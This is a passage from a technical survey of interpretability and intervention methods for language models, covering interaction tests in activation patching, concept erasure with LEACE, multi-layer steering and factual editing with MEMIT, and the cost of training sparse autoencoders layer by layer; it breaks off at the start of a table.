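With more sites, more of these terms can stay hidden. Kadu and colleagues consider rules made of products of up to three site values, with linear connections between the sites. Patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of this set of rules for two sites or 71.4% for five, and their formula gives 89% for ten. Curved connections hide fewer dimensions, and connections through a softmax hide none of these polynomial rules.

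Connections in trained networks aren't perfectly straight, so single-site patching always detected some of the interaction suggested by the connection in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, but the signal was often weak. In 171 of the runs, patching both sites together produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large.

They also propose a direct test. Let Y(u, v) be the output with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for a site's clean output. The test computes

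T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the two-layer network, with both replacement outputs equal to 0, the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and T = 1 − 2 − 3 + 4 = 0. The effects add exactly once the second layer's output is fixed, so the earlier mismatch between the separate ablation effects (3 and 1) and the joint effect (3) arose only because that layer recomputed its output.

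Kadu and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 small, with a name-suppressing head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, the typical size of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect. The largest value within a run was typically 17.4% of that effect. A second experiment on 24 new prompts met both preregistered size limits. So on this connection, a researcher can usually reuse the name mover's measured effect, as long as its output stays fixed.

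In normal operation, the output does not stay fixed. The name-suppressing heads act mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, and the test blocks that route by design. The small values of T are therefore compatible with the large joint effects that Gong and colleagues found among the name movers and their backups. Those effects arise because later heads respond to changes in earlier ones.

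The test takes two extra runs for each pair of replacement values. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing each pair once would take about 19,000 runs. These runs can all share batches, unlike the steps of ACDC, but testing pairs would miss a behaviour that depends on three heads at once.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen even when every patched value is normal by itself. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two of these inputs give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the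 origin and therefore outside the circle. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

They also measured the shift for three common methods: patching along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other.

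Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the shift does not change the result of that step. The same shift can still change the output of another component that reads the stream through different weights. It is harmless overall only if the final output is the same after all the later layers have run.

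Other shifts activate pathways that the network does not normally use. The patched model may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason, or behave differently on inputs that the researcher didn't test. In the two-layer network, for example, suppose that real inputs always send the second layer a value above 2. The layer then subtracts 2, and its threshold has no effect. Ablating the first layer sends the second layer a value of 1, and the threshold now changes the output. The measured drop of 3 is correct for the ablated network, but it depends on a threshold that never affects the network's ordinary behaviour.

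Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations while training DAS. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy on the patching task. They present it as a first step, since staying close to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. Joint patching makes the problem harder to avoid, because to separate two sites' effects, a researcher has to change an early site while holding a later one fixed, and the network may never produce that combination on its own.

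## Erasing, steering and editing at several layers

Patching and ablation alter a network only during an experiment. Developers who erase a concept, steer a behaviour or edit a fact want the change to stay in place while people use the model, and they often make it at several layers at once. A change fitted on the unmodified network then receives activations that changes at earlier layers have already altered. Independent fitting does not account for this, ordered fitting corrects for it one layer at a time, and joint fitting trains all the changes against one objective. Few studies compare these methods while keeping everything else the same, so much of the evidence is indirect.

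### Erasing a concept from every layer

Concept erasure removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations so that later layers cannot use it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property. The guarantee relies on the fact that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

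Many changes would make the averages equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE finds the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions in which the class averages differ after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. All four come from averages and covariances, without a training loop.

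The method also removes little, deleting only 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, had deleted 360 dimensions after 20 rounds and still left some of the information readable. According to *LEACE*, deleting that much at several layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

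Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer. *LEACE* warns that fitting all the erasers on the unmodified model and then applying them together may leave part of the concept in place, because each eraser changes what later layers receive.

For example, suppose two groups of inputs differ by 2, on average, in the first coordinate of the activation. In the second coordinate, half of one group has the value 1 and half has −1, while the other group always has 0, so the averages agree. The next layer applies max(0, x) to the second coordinate and writes the result into a third coordinate, which then averages 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. In the unmodified model, the groups now differ by (2, 0, 0.5), and an eraser fitted there deletes that one direction. If an earlier eraser has already removed the difference in the first coordinate, the groups differ by (0, 0, 0.5). Because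 this difference points in another direction, a plain perpendicular projection fitted on the unmodified model would leave 97% of its length.

Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in layer order, fitting each one to states that the earlier erasers have already scrubbed. The experiments used 4.2 million tokens for fitting, and storing the states between layers took up to 500 gigabytes.

The table shows how well several models predict text, in bits per byte (lower is better), after scrubbing removes part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. The control erases a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. SAL is an older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations.

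| Model | Unmodified | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE made every model much worse, while erasing a random subspace made almost no difference. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely on part-of-speech information. SAL removed the same concept but did more damage than LEACE, so estimates of how much a model relies on a concept depend on the erasure method.

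The loss of part-of-speech information probably doesn't explain all of the damage. Guessing from token frequencies alone takes 2.66 bits per byte on the Pythia data, and two of the scrubbed Pythia models in the table do worse than that, even though a model that had lost only parts of speech could still use those frequencies. Scrubbing may have put the later layers into states they process poorly. The random control cannot rule this out, because random directions probably carry much less of the activations' variance than the scrubbed directions.

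Both erasure methods in the table used ordered fitting, so the results do not measure how much the order contributes. The case for ordered fitting rests on the argument about changed inputs. *LEACE* calls for further tests with narrower concepts and with measures of behaviour.

Later computation can also undo part of an erasure. In another experiment, LEACE removed gender from BERT's final activations. This reduced the bias of a classifier that predicts people's professions from those activations, narrowing the gap between its hit rates for women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations widened the gap again to 0.158.

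### Steering maps fitted in order

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) directly compare ordered and independent fitting in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Their method, activation transport, gives each neuron its own straight-line rule, T(a) = ωa + β. To make a model less toxic, they record a neuron's values on toxic and non-toxic sentences, sort both lists and fit a line that maps the toxic values to the non-toxic ones. If the toxic values are 1, 2 and 3 and the non-toxic ones are 2, 4 and 6, the rule is T(a) = 2a. A simpler version only shifts the average; here it would add 2 to each toxic value, giving 3, 4 and 5.

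They normally fit the maps in order, but in an appendix they also test maps fitted independently, all at once on the unmodified model. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and then the perplexity on Wikipedia text, each with independent fitting first and ordered fitting second. Without steering, toxicity was 4.08% for Gemma-2 2B and 5.80% for Llama 3 8B.

| Model and place of the maps | Map | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
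|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, attention | shift | 1.12, 1.06 | 13.90, 14.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B, attention | line | 0.97, 0.90 | 14.04, 14.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B, normalisation | shift | 0.62, 0.54 | 14.11, 14.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B, normalisation | line | 0.65, 0.56 | 14.54, 14.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, attention | shift | 1.40, 1.38 | 9.35, 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, attention | line | 1.38, 1.35 | 9.38, 9.56 |

Ordered fitting gave lower toxicity than independent fitting in all six comparisons, but independent fitting achieved at least 97% of the reduction each time, and every difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Ordered fitting also did better in five of the six cases on a second measure, which used a language model as judge.

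Perplexity was also slightly higher with ordered fitting in every row. The ordered maps may therefore just be a little stronger, in which case strengthening the independent maps might give the same result. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues conclude that ordered fitting conditions the model more effectively, but their results support a small advantage at most.

It also takes little extra computation. They estimate that ordered fitting needs twice as many forward passes, one to collect each layer's activations and one to run the layer again with its map in place. Elapsed time increases more than computation does, because Gemma-2 2B has 52 such normalisation sites and each fit has to wait for the one before. The fitted maps can be merged into the model's existing weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

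### Training all the maps together

In Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, an overlapping team at Apple argues that fitting each map for its own layer generalises poorly. Their method, LinEAS, uses the same straight-line rules but trains them all against one objective:

C = Σ Δ(ξ_l, η_l), summed over the layers l.

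Here ξ_l is the set of activations that toxic sentences produce at layer l with all the maps in place, and η_l is the set that non-toxic sentences produce in the unmodified network. For each neuron, Δ sorts both sets of values and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. For example, comparing 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 4 and 6 gives (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. The gradient runs back through the whole network, so training adjusts the map at an early layer to reduce the mismatch it causes at later ones.

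The comparison covers several fitting methods, each using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Two baselines fit each layer independently. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference between the two groups' activations to the residual stream, and ITI-C shifts attention outputs along a direction learned by a linear classifier. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic answers to prompts designed to provoke them, followed by accuracy on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores about 25%.

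| Model | Unmodified | CAA at all layers | ITI-C | Ordered transport | LinEAS (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 23.1, 61.0 | 5.8, 37.7 | 18.2, 60.9 | 13.9, 60.1 | 12.7, 60.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 13.4, 53.0 | 2.4, 26.9 | 7.2, 52.8 | 7.8, 52.4 | 4.0, 52.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 18.6, 48.3 | 0.3, 23.1 | 15.2, 48.5 | 11.1, 47.7 | 12.1, 48.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 25.2, 74.3 | 9.3, 48.6 | 20.7, 74.2 | 16.0, 73.6 | 15.4, 73.6 |

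Applying CAA at all layers gave the lowest toxicity, but only because it ruined the models, which then produced random text that was rarely toxic. On DeepSeek 7B, perplexity rose from 8.5 to more than 1,000. Adding the vector only at the middle layer kept most of the models' abilities but hardly reduced toxicity.

The residual stream probably explains the collapse. If layer 5 writes a difference between the two groups and the stream carries it unchanged to layer 25, the unmodified model has the same difference at all 21 layers. Fitting each layer independently on that model then adds the same vector 21 times. ITI-C and the transport maps avoid this repetition because they alter the output of one part of a layer before it joins the stream.

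Joint training beat ordered fitting on three of the four models, and on DeepSeek the difference was within the variation between runs. The gap was largest on Gemma, but there the two methods were applied at different sites. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues chose the best type of site for each method, which put LinEAS on the normalisation layers and ordered transport on the attention outputs. This also gave LinEAS twice as many parameters. On a different set of prompts, LinEAS lowered Gemma's toxicity to 0.73%. The 2024 study had reached 0.56% on prompts from the same collection, using ordered maps on the normalisation layers. The choice of site and the amount of data may therefore explain part of LinEAS's advantage.

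Joint fitting also takes far longer. LinEAS took 564 seconds to run 1,000 training steps in sequence, about 35 times as long as ordered transport, which took 16 seconds. ITI-C took 4 seconds, and reinforcement learning with the toxicity classifier as its reward took 5,940 seconds.

Joint training takes longer, but it can also be used to select where to intervene. A penalty on the number of altered neurons makes it possible to compare neurons in different layers, which separate fits cannot do. On Qwen 7B, altering about 1% of the available neurons reduced toxicity as much as altering all of them and did slightly less harm to the model's other abilities.

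Training the layers together does not guarantee that two separately trained interventions will work when combined. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained maps for five concepts, including "elephant" and "football", then applied two sets of maps one after the other. Used alone, ordered maps produced their concept in 82% of the generated texts and LinEAS maps in 73%. When two sets were combined, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of texts with ordered maps and 19% with the best LinEAS maps. Asking for both concepts in the prompt produced both in 17% of texts.

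### Joint training over part or all of the network

Intervening on a window of a few neighbouring layers is a compromise between intervening on one layer and on the whole network. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) tests windows of two and four layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. It extends distributed alignment search, which learns the directions that hold a chosen variable, by training a separate set of directions at each layer of the window with one shared objective.

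The variable was an entity's category. Replacing Amsterdam's category with Australia's should make the model answer that Amsterdam is a country, but still answer that it belongs to the Netherlands. The score is the average of the success rates on these two tests.

| Directions per layer | Total directions | Score for categories | Gain over one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 at two layers | 1,024 | 0.643 | 0.059 |
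| 256 at four layers | 1,024 | 0.660 | 0.077 |
| 512 at four layers | 2,048 | 0.667 | 0.102 |

The gains are measured against a single layer with the same total number of directions, so extra capacity does not explain them. Most of the improvement came from preserving other facts. With 1,024 directions, the best single layer changed the category in 59% of cases and preserved the other fact in 58%. The best four-layer window changed the category in 55% and preserved the other fact in 77%. On a second task, about the parent of a category, the same method gained only 0.018 to 0.033.

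Restricting the search to neighbouring layers also keeps it short, since a 36-layer model has 33 windows of four neighbouring layers but 58,905 possible sets of four. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl compare joint windows with single layers, but not with directions trained separately and then combined, so the benefit could come from using several layers, from training their directions together, or both.

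Joint steering at every layer can do better still than a single layer, according to Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They train one steering vector per layer so that the activations match those that a written instruction produces. The loss adds up the mismatch at all layers, which discourages an early vector from making later layers harder to match. On three personality traits, at the same level of coherence as prompting, they obtained these trait scores:

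| Model | One layer | All layers, joint | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

These vectors are added to the residual stream at every layer, as CAA's were, but without the same collapse. The studies differ in tasks and data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result is what we would expect if joint training keeps the vectors from accumulating. All-layer steering still reduces coherence in some settings. In an instruction-following test on Gemma-2 9B, steering with a strength that varies by token followed 66.1% of instructions at one layer and 71.9% at all layers, but coherence fell from 95.5 to 82.3.

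### Choosing a few layers to steer

Developers can avoid joint training by steering only a few layers, but they then have to choose which ones. A 32-layer network has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, and trying each set on 100 test questions would take 496,000 steered runs for a single behaviour. Laboratories could do the runs in parallel, but few would want to pay for them.

Some methods score layers without steering the model, using the same activations used to compute the steering vectors. LayerNavigator (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds two quantities for each layer: how well the layer separates examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and how closely the difference within each pair of examples points along the steering vector.

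*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, November 2026) instead scores each layer by the spread of those differences. The method treats the difference within each pair as a point, connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines, and uses the total length as the layer's score. The paper proves that more variation between examples raises this score and lowers LayerNavigator's measure of separation, so the two can rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show that a longer network means better steering, which only the experiments can test.

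The standard procedure runs the model once on about 700 pairs of examples, picks the K layers with the highest scores and adds all K steering vectors together. This assumes that vectors measured on the unsteered model still suit the model after the first vector is added. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried a version that adds one vector, reruns all the examples through the steered model, recomputes the scores and vectors, and picks the next layer. This version needs K sequential passes over the examples instead of one.

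The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the target personality, in percent, over six traits.

| Model | Two layers, one extraction | Two layers, re-extracted | Three layers, one extraction | Three layers, re-extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.38 | 80.41 | 80.49 | 78.13 |
| Llama 8B | 84.26 | 84.11 | 85.91 | 85.58 |
| Qwen 3B | 60.90 | 61.63 | 61.07 | 61.22 |
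| Qwen 7B | 85.85 | 85.78 | 85.88 | 85.66 |
| Qwen 32B | 83.91 | 83.53 | 83.66 | 83.33 |

Re-extraction did worse in eight of the ten comparisons and scored 0.39 points lower on average across all ten. With layers chosen by LayerNavigator, re-extraction did better in six of ten. The extra passes therefore brought no reliable benefit.

Re-extraction can change both the vectors and the choice of layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ordered fitting. The experiment also adds the vectors in order of score, not depth. If the first vector is added at layer 20 and the next at layer 12, the layer 20 vector is again applied to activations it was not fitted to.

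The choice of layers mattered much more than when the method measured them. On Qwen 3B, choosing layers with a variant of the standard score that ignores the lengths of the differences gave 79.71% with three layers and one extraction, compared with 61.07% for the standard score. The unsteered model reached 64.26%, so the standard choice of layers was worse than no steering.

Testing layers by steering them still gives better choices. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, train a selector that picks layers for each prompt. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, it averaged 81.25% against TopoSteer's 78.90%, but took 15.9 minutes against TopoSteer's 8.4.

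However, the gains from intervening at single layers do not add up when the interventions are combined. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) tested a 36-layer model and found 21 layers where intervening at that layer alone raised accuracy, by at most 1.17 percentage points in validation. Intervening at all 21 together raised accuracy by only 1.36 points, from 31.56% to 32.92%, and intervening at all 36 lowered it to 29.41%.

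### Why order may matter more for erasure

Ordered fitting has a clear rationale for erasure but made little difference in the steering experiments. None of these studies compares the two kinds of change directly, so the following explanation is an inference.

Suppose a developer adds a steering vector v at an early layer and measures the difference between the two groups' averages again at a later one, with both groups passing through the steered model. To a first approximation, the new difference is

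d + (J₁ − J₂)v,

where d is the difference in the unmodified model, and J₁ and J₂ describe how the layers in between respond to small changes in each group. Both groups receive the same v. If the layers respond to it in much the same way, its effect cancels and re-extraction returns nearly the same vector as before.

Erasing the difference between groups at one layer also removes whatever that difference would have contributed at later layers. The difference that remains there can point in a new direction. A later-layer eraser fitted on the unmodified model then deletes a direction that may no longer matter and misses the new one.

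Erasure also tolerates less error than steering. A steering vector that is 10% too long, or slightly off in direction, still pushes the model roughly the right way. An eraser is supposed to leave nothing a linear classifier can detect, so even a small remaining difference breaks its guarantee, and a later layer can amplify it.

Re-extracting in this way would not stop repeated additions from accumulating either. If the groups average 1 and 3 and both are shifted by 2, they still differ by 2 at the next layer, so the procedure applies the same shift again. If only the first group went through the modified model, no difference would remain. TopoSteer's re-extraction sends both groups through, as does the ordered procedure that Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues define. LinEAS compares steered toxic sentences with non-toxic ones from the unmodified network, so its objective penalises overshooting.

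Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test of erasure by fitting the same LEACE erasers both independently and in order. They could then train new probes at every layer of the two scrubbed models to measure how much of the concept each model retains.

### Spreading a factual edit over several layers

Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, can insert thousands of facts at once by changing MLP weights in several consecutive layers. It combines a target computed once on the unmodified model with weight changes fitted in order. For an edit to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, it works as follows:

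1. For each fact, take the activation at the last token of the subject, such as the name of a person, in layer 8. Adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. The result is the target.
2. Measure the gap between the target and the current activation at layer 8, and assign one fifth of it to layer 4.
3. Change layer 4's weights to produce that share for the edited facts while altering the outputs for a sample of other facts as little as possible.
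4. Run the model again with the new weights, measure the remaining gap and assign a quarter of it to layer 5. Continue until layer 8 takes whatever is left.

In general, layer l receives

gap / (L − l + 1),

where L is the last edited layer. If the gap is 10 and every share arrives intact, each of the five layers contributes 2. If layers 4 to 7 each deliver only half of their share, remeasuring the gap leaves 4.9 for layer 8, which then makes up the shortfall.

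This formula works only if the gap is remeasured after each layer's edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the gap as the same for every layer. Taken literally, that would assign the layers changes of 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, which add up to more than twice the change needed. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the gap as the amount that remains after the previous layer's edit.

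Liu and colleagues also tested whether a push at an early layer moves layer 8 in the intended direction. MEMIT measures the gap at layer 8 but adds part of it at layer 4, as though the layers in between would pass it on unchanged. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, they measured the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) between each push and its effect at layer 8.

| Edited layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
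|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

At layer 4, the effect is about 70 degrees away from the intended direction. It still helps on balance because the similarity is positive, but much of the movement is perpendicular to that direction, and later edits have to correct it. The similarity falls with each additional layer of distance, which suggests that the scheme would not work across many more layers.

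Computing a separate target for each layer would avoid this mismatch, but each target needs its own gradient descent through the rest of the model. Separately computed targets may also be incompatible, since many different activations can lead to the same answer. Liu and colleagues propose computing one target at the first edited layer, running the model forward from there, and using the resulting activations at the later layers as those layers' targets. These targets are compatible because they come from the same run, and the method takes no more computation than MEMIT. Liu and colleagues report that it improves on MEMIT and several newer editing methods.

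An edit can be inaccurate even when its target activations are accurate, because the weight changes only approximate those targets and the approximation can fail, as *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) points out. Editing several layers still seems to work better than editing one. In an experiment with a different editing method on Llama 3 8B, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports the weakest results from editing one layer fixed in advance, better results from editing one chosen layer, and the best from editing the chosen layer and its neighbours.

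*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) computes the core of the update only once, at the last edited layer, and scales it for the earlier ones. This makes this stage up to n times faster for n edited layers.

An edit's effects can also appear far from the edited weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examined MEMIT edits made to layers 4 to 8 and found that the MLPs in those layers contributed little differently to the answer. The large change came from attention in layers 17 to 22, which MEMIT had not edited.

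*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested MEMIT's five-layer update as a whole and in parts. The paper measures a side effect of editing with a ratio that stays near 1 when nothing changes. The full update lowered the ratio to 0.62, a drop of 0.38. Each layer's update applied alone left the ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, and the five separate effects added up to a drop of only about 0.03, so testing the updates one at a time would have missed the side effect. Leaving out any one layer's update brought the ratio back up to between 0.79 and 0.85, which removed about half of the effect.

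## Dictionaries trained layer by layer

Researchers usually fit sparse autoencoders (SAEs) independently, one per layer, on the activations of the unmodified model. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce

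‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features).

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation worse. TopK SAEs don't need the penalty, because they keep only the K strongest features for each token.

The objective for one layer doesn't involve any other layer, so the procedure is simple:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and save the activations at every layer.
2. Shuffle the saved vectors, so that each batch mixes tokens from many documents.
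3. Train a separate SAE on each layer's vectors.

A deeper model needs more SAE training jobs, but they can all run at the same time on different machines.

The main drawback of training dictionaries layer by layer is that the training must be repeated for every layer. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) write the total computation as A + L·T, where A is the computation for running the model, L is the number of layers, and T is the computation for training one SAE. Their totals for the 16-layer Pythia-1B, with a billion training tokens, imply that the SAEs account for about 86% of the computation. The dictionaries can also have more parameters in total than the model. With 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, a single SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 1.07 billion parameters, so SAEs for all 32 layers have 34 billion.

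### The scale of Gemma Scope 2

For Gemma Scope (2024), its first large release of dictionaries, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. The second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce it.

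The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists the dictionaries. Each layer has 20, made up of 12 SAEs and eight transcoders. The SAEs are trained at three places (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), with two widths and two levels of sparsity at each. The 27B model has 62 layers and therefore 1,240 dictionaries, and its chat version has another 1,240. Four layers of each model have further dictionaries, some with a million features.

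Storage reaches this scale because the activations are large. Saving them for a billion tokens, at a width of 4,096 and at three places in each of 32 layers, takes 786 terabytes, and the release covers several models.

The team found it harder to extend single dictionaries over many layers. When one dictionary covers several layers, its batches grow in proportion to the number of layers, and its parameters grow with the square of that number. Computation also grows with the square in a straightforward implementation, but McDougall and colleagues made the growth roughly proportional by skipping inactive features. Although they also split the parameters across many devices, they trained dictionaries that span every layer only for the two smallest models. For the larger models, they trained crosscoders, dictionaries that reconstruct the activations of several layers together, on just four layers.

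### Several reconstructions in one run

Researchers can study a single SAE's features without changing the model. But to trace how features at one layer lead to features at another, they often replace the activations at several layers with the SAEs' reconstructions, whose errors compound across layers.

An error can grow as it passes through the two-layer network. The stream is 3 after the first layer and 4 after the second. If a dictionary after the first layer reconstructs 3 as 2.7, the second layer adds 0.7 instead of 1, and the final value is 3.4. The error has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. A second dictionary, placed after the second layer, would then receive 3.4 instead of the 4 it learned to reconstruct, and would add its own error.

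Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the damage in Llama 3.1 8B by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. With SAEs at layers 10, 20 and 30, the loss was 3.55, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.9%. With seven SAEs, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, it was 7.83, or 0.04%. With five SAEs, at every sixth layer from 6 to 30, it was higher still, at almost 10. Choosing tokens at random from the whole vocabulary would give about 11.8.

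The sets of five and seven share only two layers, so the damage depends on which layers are chosen as well as how many. All three sets are far smaller than the 32 SAEs needed to cover the whole residual stream. Chen, Engels and Tegmark cite an earlier result in which inserting just one SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

They reduced the damage by changing the model to suit the dictionaries. Their method keeps all the SAEs fixed and in place, then trains small additions to the model's weight matrices so that its predictions match the original model's. This lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The method is a form of joint fitting because it trains the additions at all layers against one objective. But a researcher who uses it is studying a modified version of the original model.

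A common alternative is to measure each reconstruction error and add it back, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. This stops the errors from compounding but leaves part of every activation unexplained. It can also make a poor dictionary look better than it is, because when the features capture little of an activation, the error term accounts for more of the behaviour and a circuit may seem to need fewer features.

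### Training dictionaries against the output

Some of the damage arises because ordinary SAEs learn to reproduce activations regardless of which parts affect the model's predictions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) instead trains each SAE end to end, passing its reconstruction through the remaining layers to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.

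At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs increased loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. To keep the increase at 0.145, an ordinary SAE used 69 active features per token, while an end-to-end SAE used 28. Giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably improve them.

The end-to-end SAE reproduced the network's predictions, but it left later activations much further from the originals than an ordinary SAE did. The altered network may therefore reach the same answer by a different computation, which is a serious problem for studying the original network. Braun and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a penalty for reconstruction errors at all later layers. The resulting SAE used 37 active features and increased the loss by 0.125, and its errors in later layers were about as small as an ordinary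 SAE's.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in these experiments, but the gap can be much larger. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of six SAEs at a model's middle layer. Ordinary training needs one forward pass, which can stop at that layer, and all six SAEs can share the activations. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take four times the computation of one forward pass. These passes must continue to the model's output, which doubles the computation, and each SAE needs its own passes. The computation needed to run the model therefore rises by a factor of 4 × 2 × 6 = 48. End-to-end training also prevents shuffling individual tokens, because later layers need the whole text to make their predictions.

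Most of the benefit doesn't require training end to end from the start. Karvonen trained SAEs normally and added the KL objective only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run. This removed 20 to 50% of the extra loss. On Gemma-2 2B, it usually matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, but it did worse when only 20 features could be active. Several other corrections, such as adding a small linear map after the SAE, brought similar gains, but the gains were not additive when he combined them. He concludes that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that any of these methods can remove.

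The short fine-tuning lowered the loss and improved some SAEs on tests of whether single features match known concepts, but it made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. McDougall and colleagues applied the method to only a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

Both end-to-end studies insert one dictionary at a time. Their objectives account for how later layers respond to that dictionary's errors, but not for a second dictionary in a later layer.

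### One dictionary for several layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream. Ghilardi and colleagues use this similarity to train fewer SAEs. They measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, scaled from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. They start with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest average angle between a layer in one and a layer in the other.

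To choose the number of groups, they take the largest distance within each group and average these maxima. They use the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2, or 36 degrees. For example, three groups with maxima of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 pass because their average is 0.17, even though one of them is above 0.2. The last layer always gets its own SAE because its activations behave differently.

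The rule gave six groups for the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, nine for the 24 layers of Pythia-410M and six for the 16 layers of Pythia-1B. Counting the forward passes, this saved 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7% of the computation, respectively. Each group's SAE trained on a billion tokens, and each token's activation came from a random layer in the group.

The table shows the percentage by which the model's loss rose when a reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer. All three approaches used the same amount of computation.

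| Approach | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
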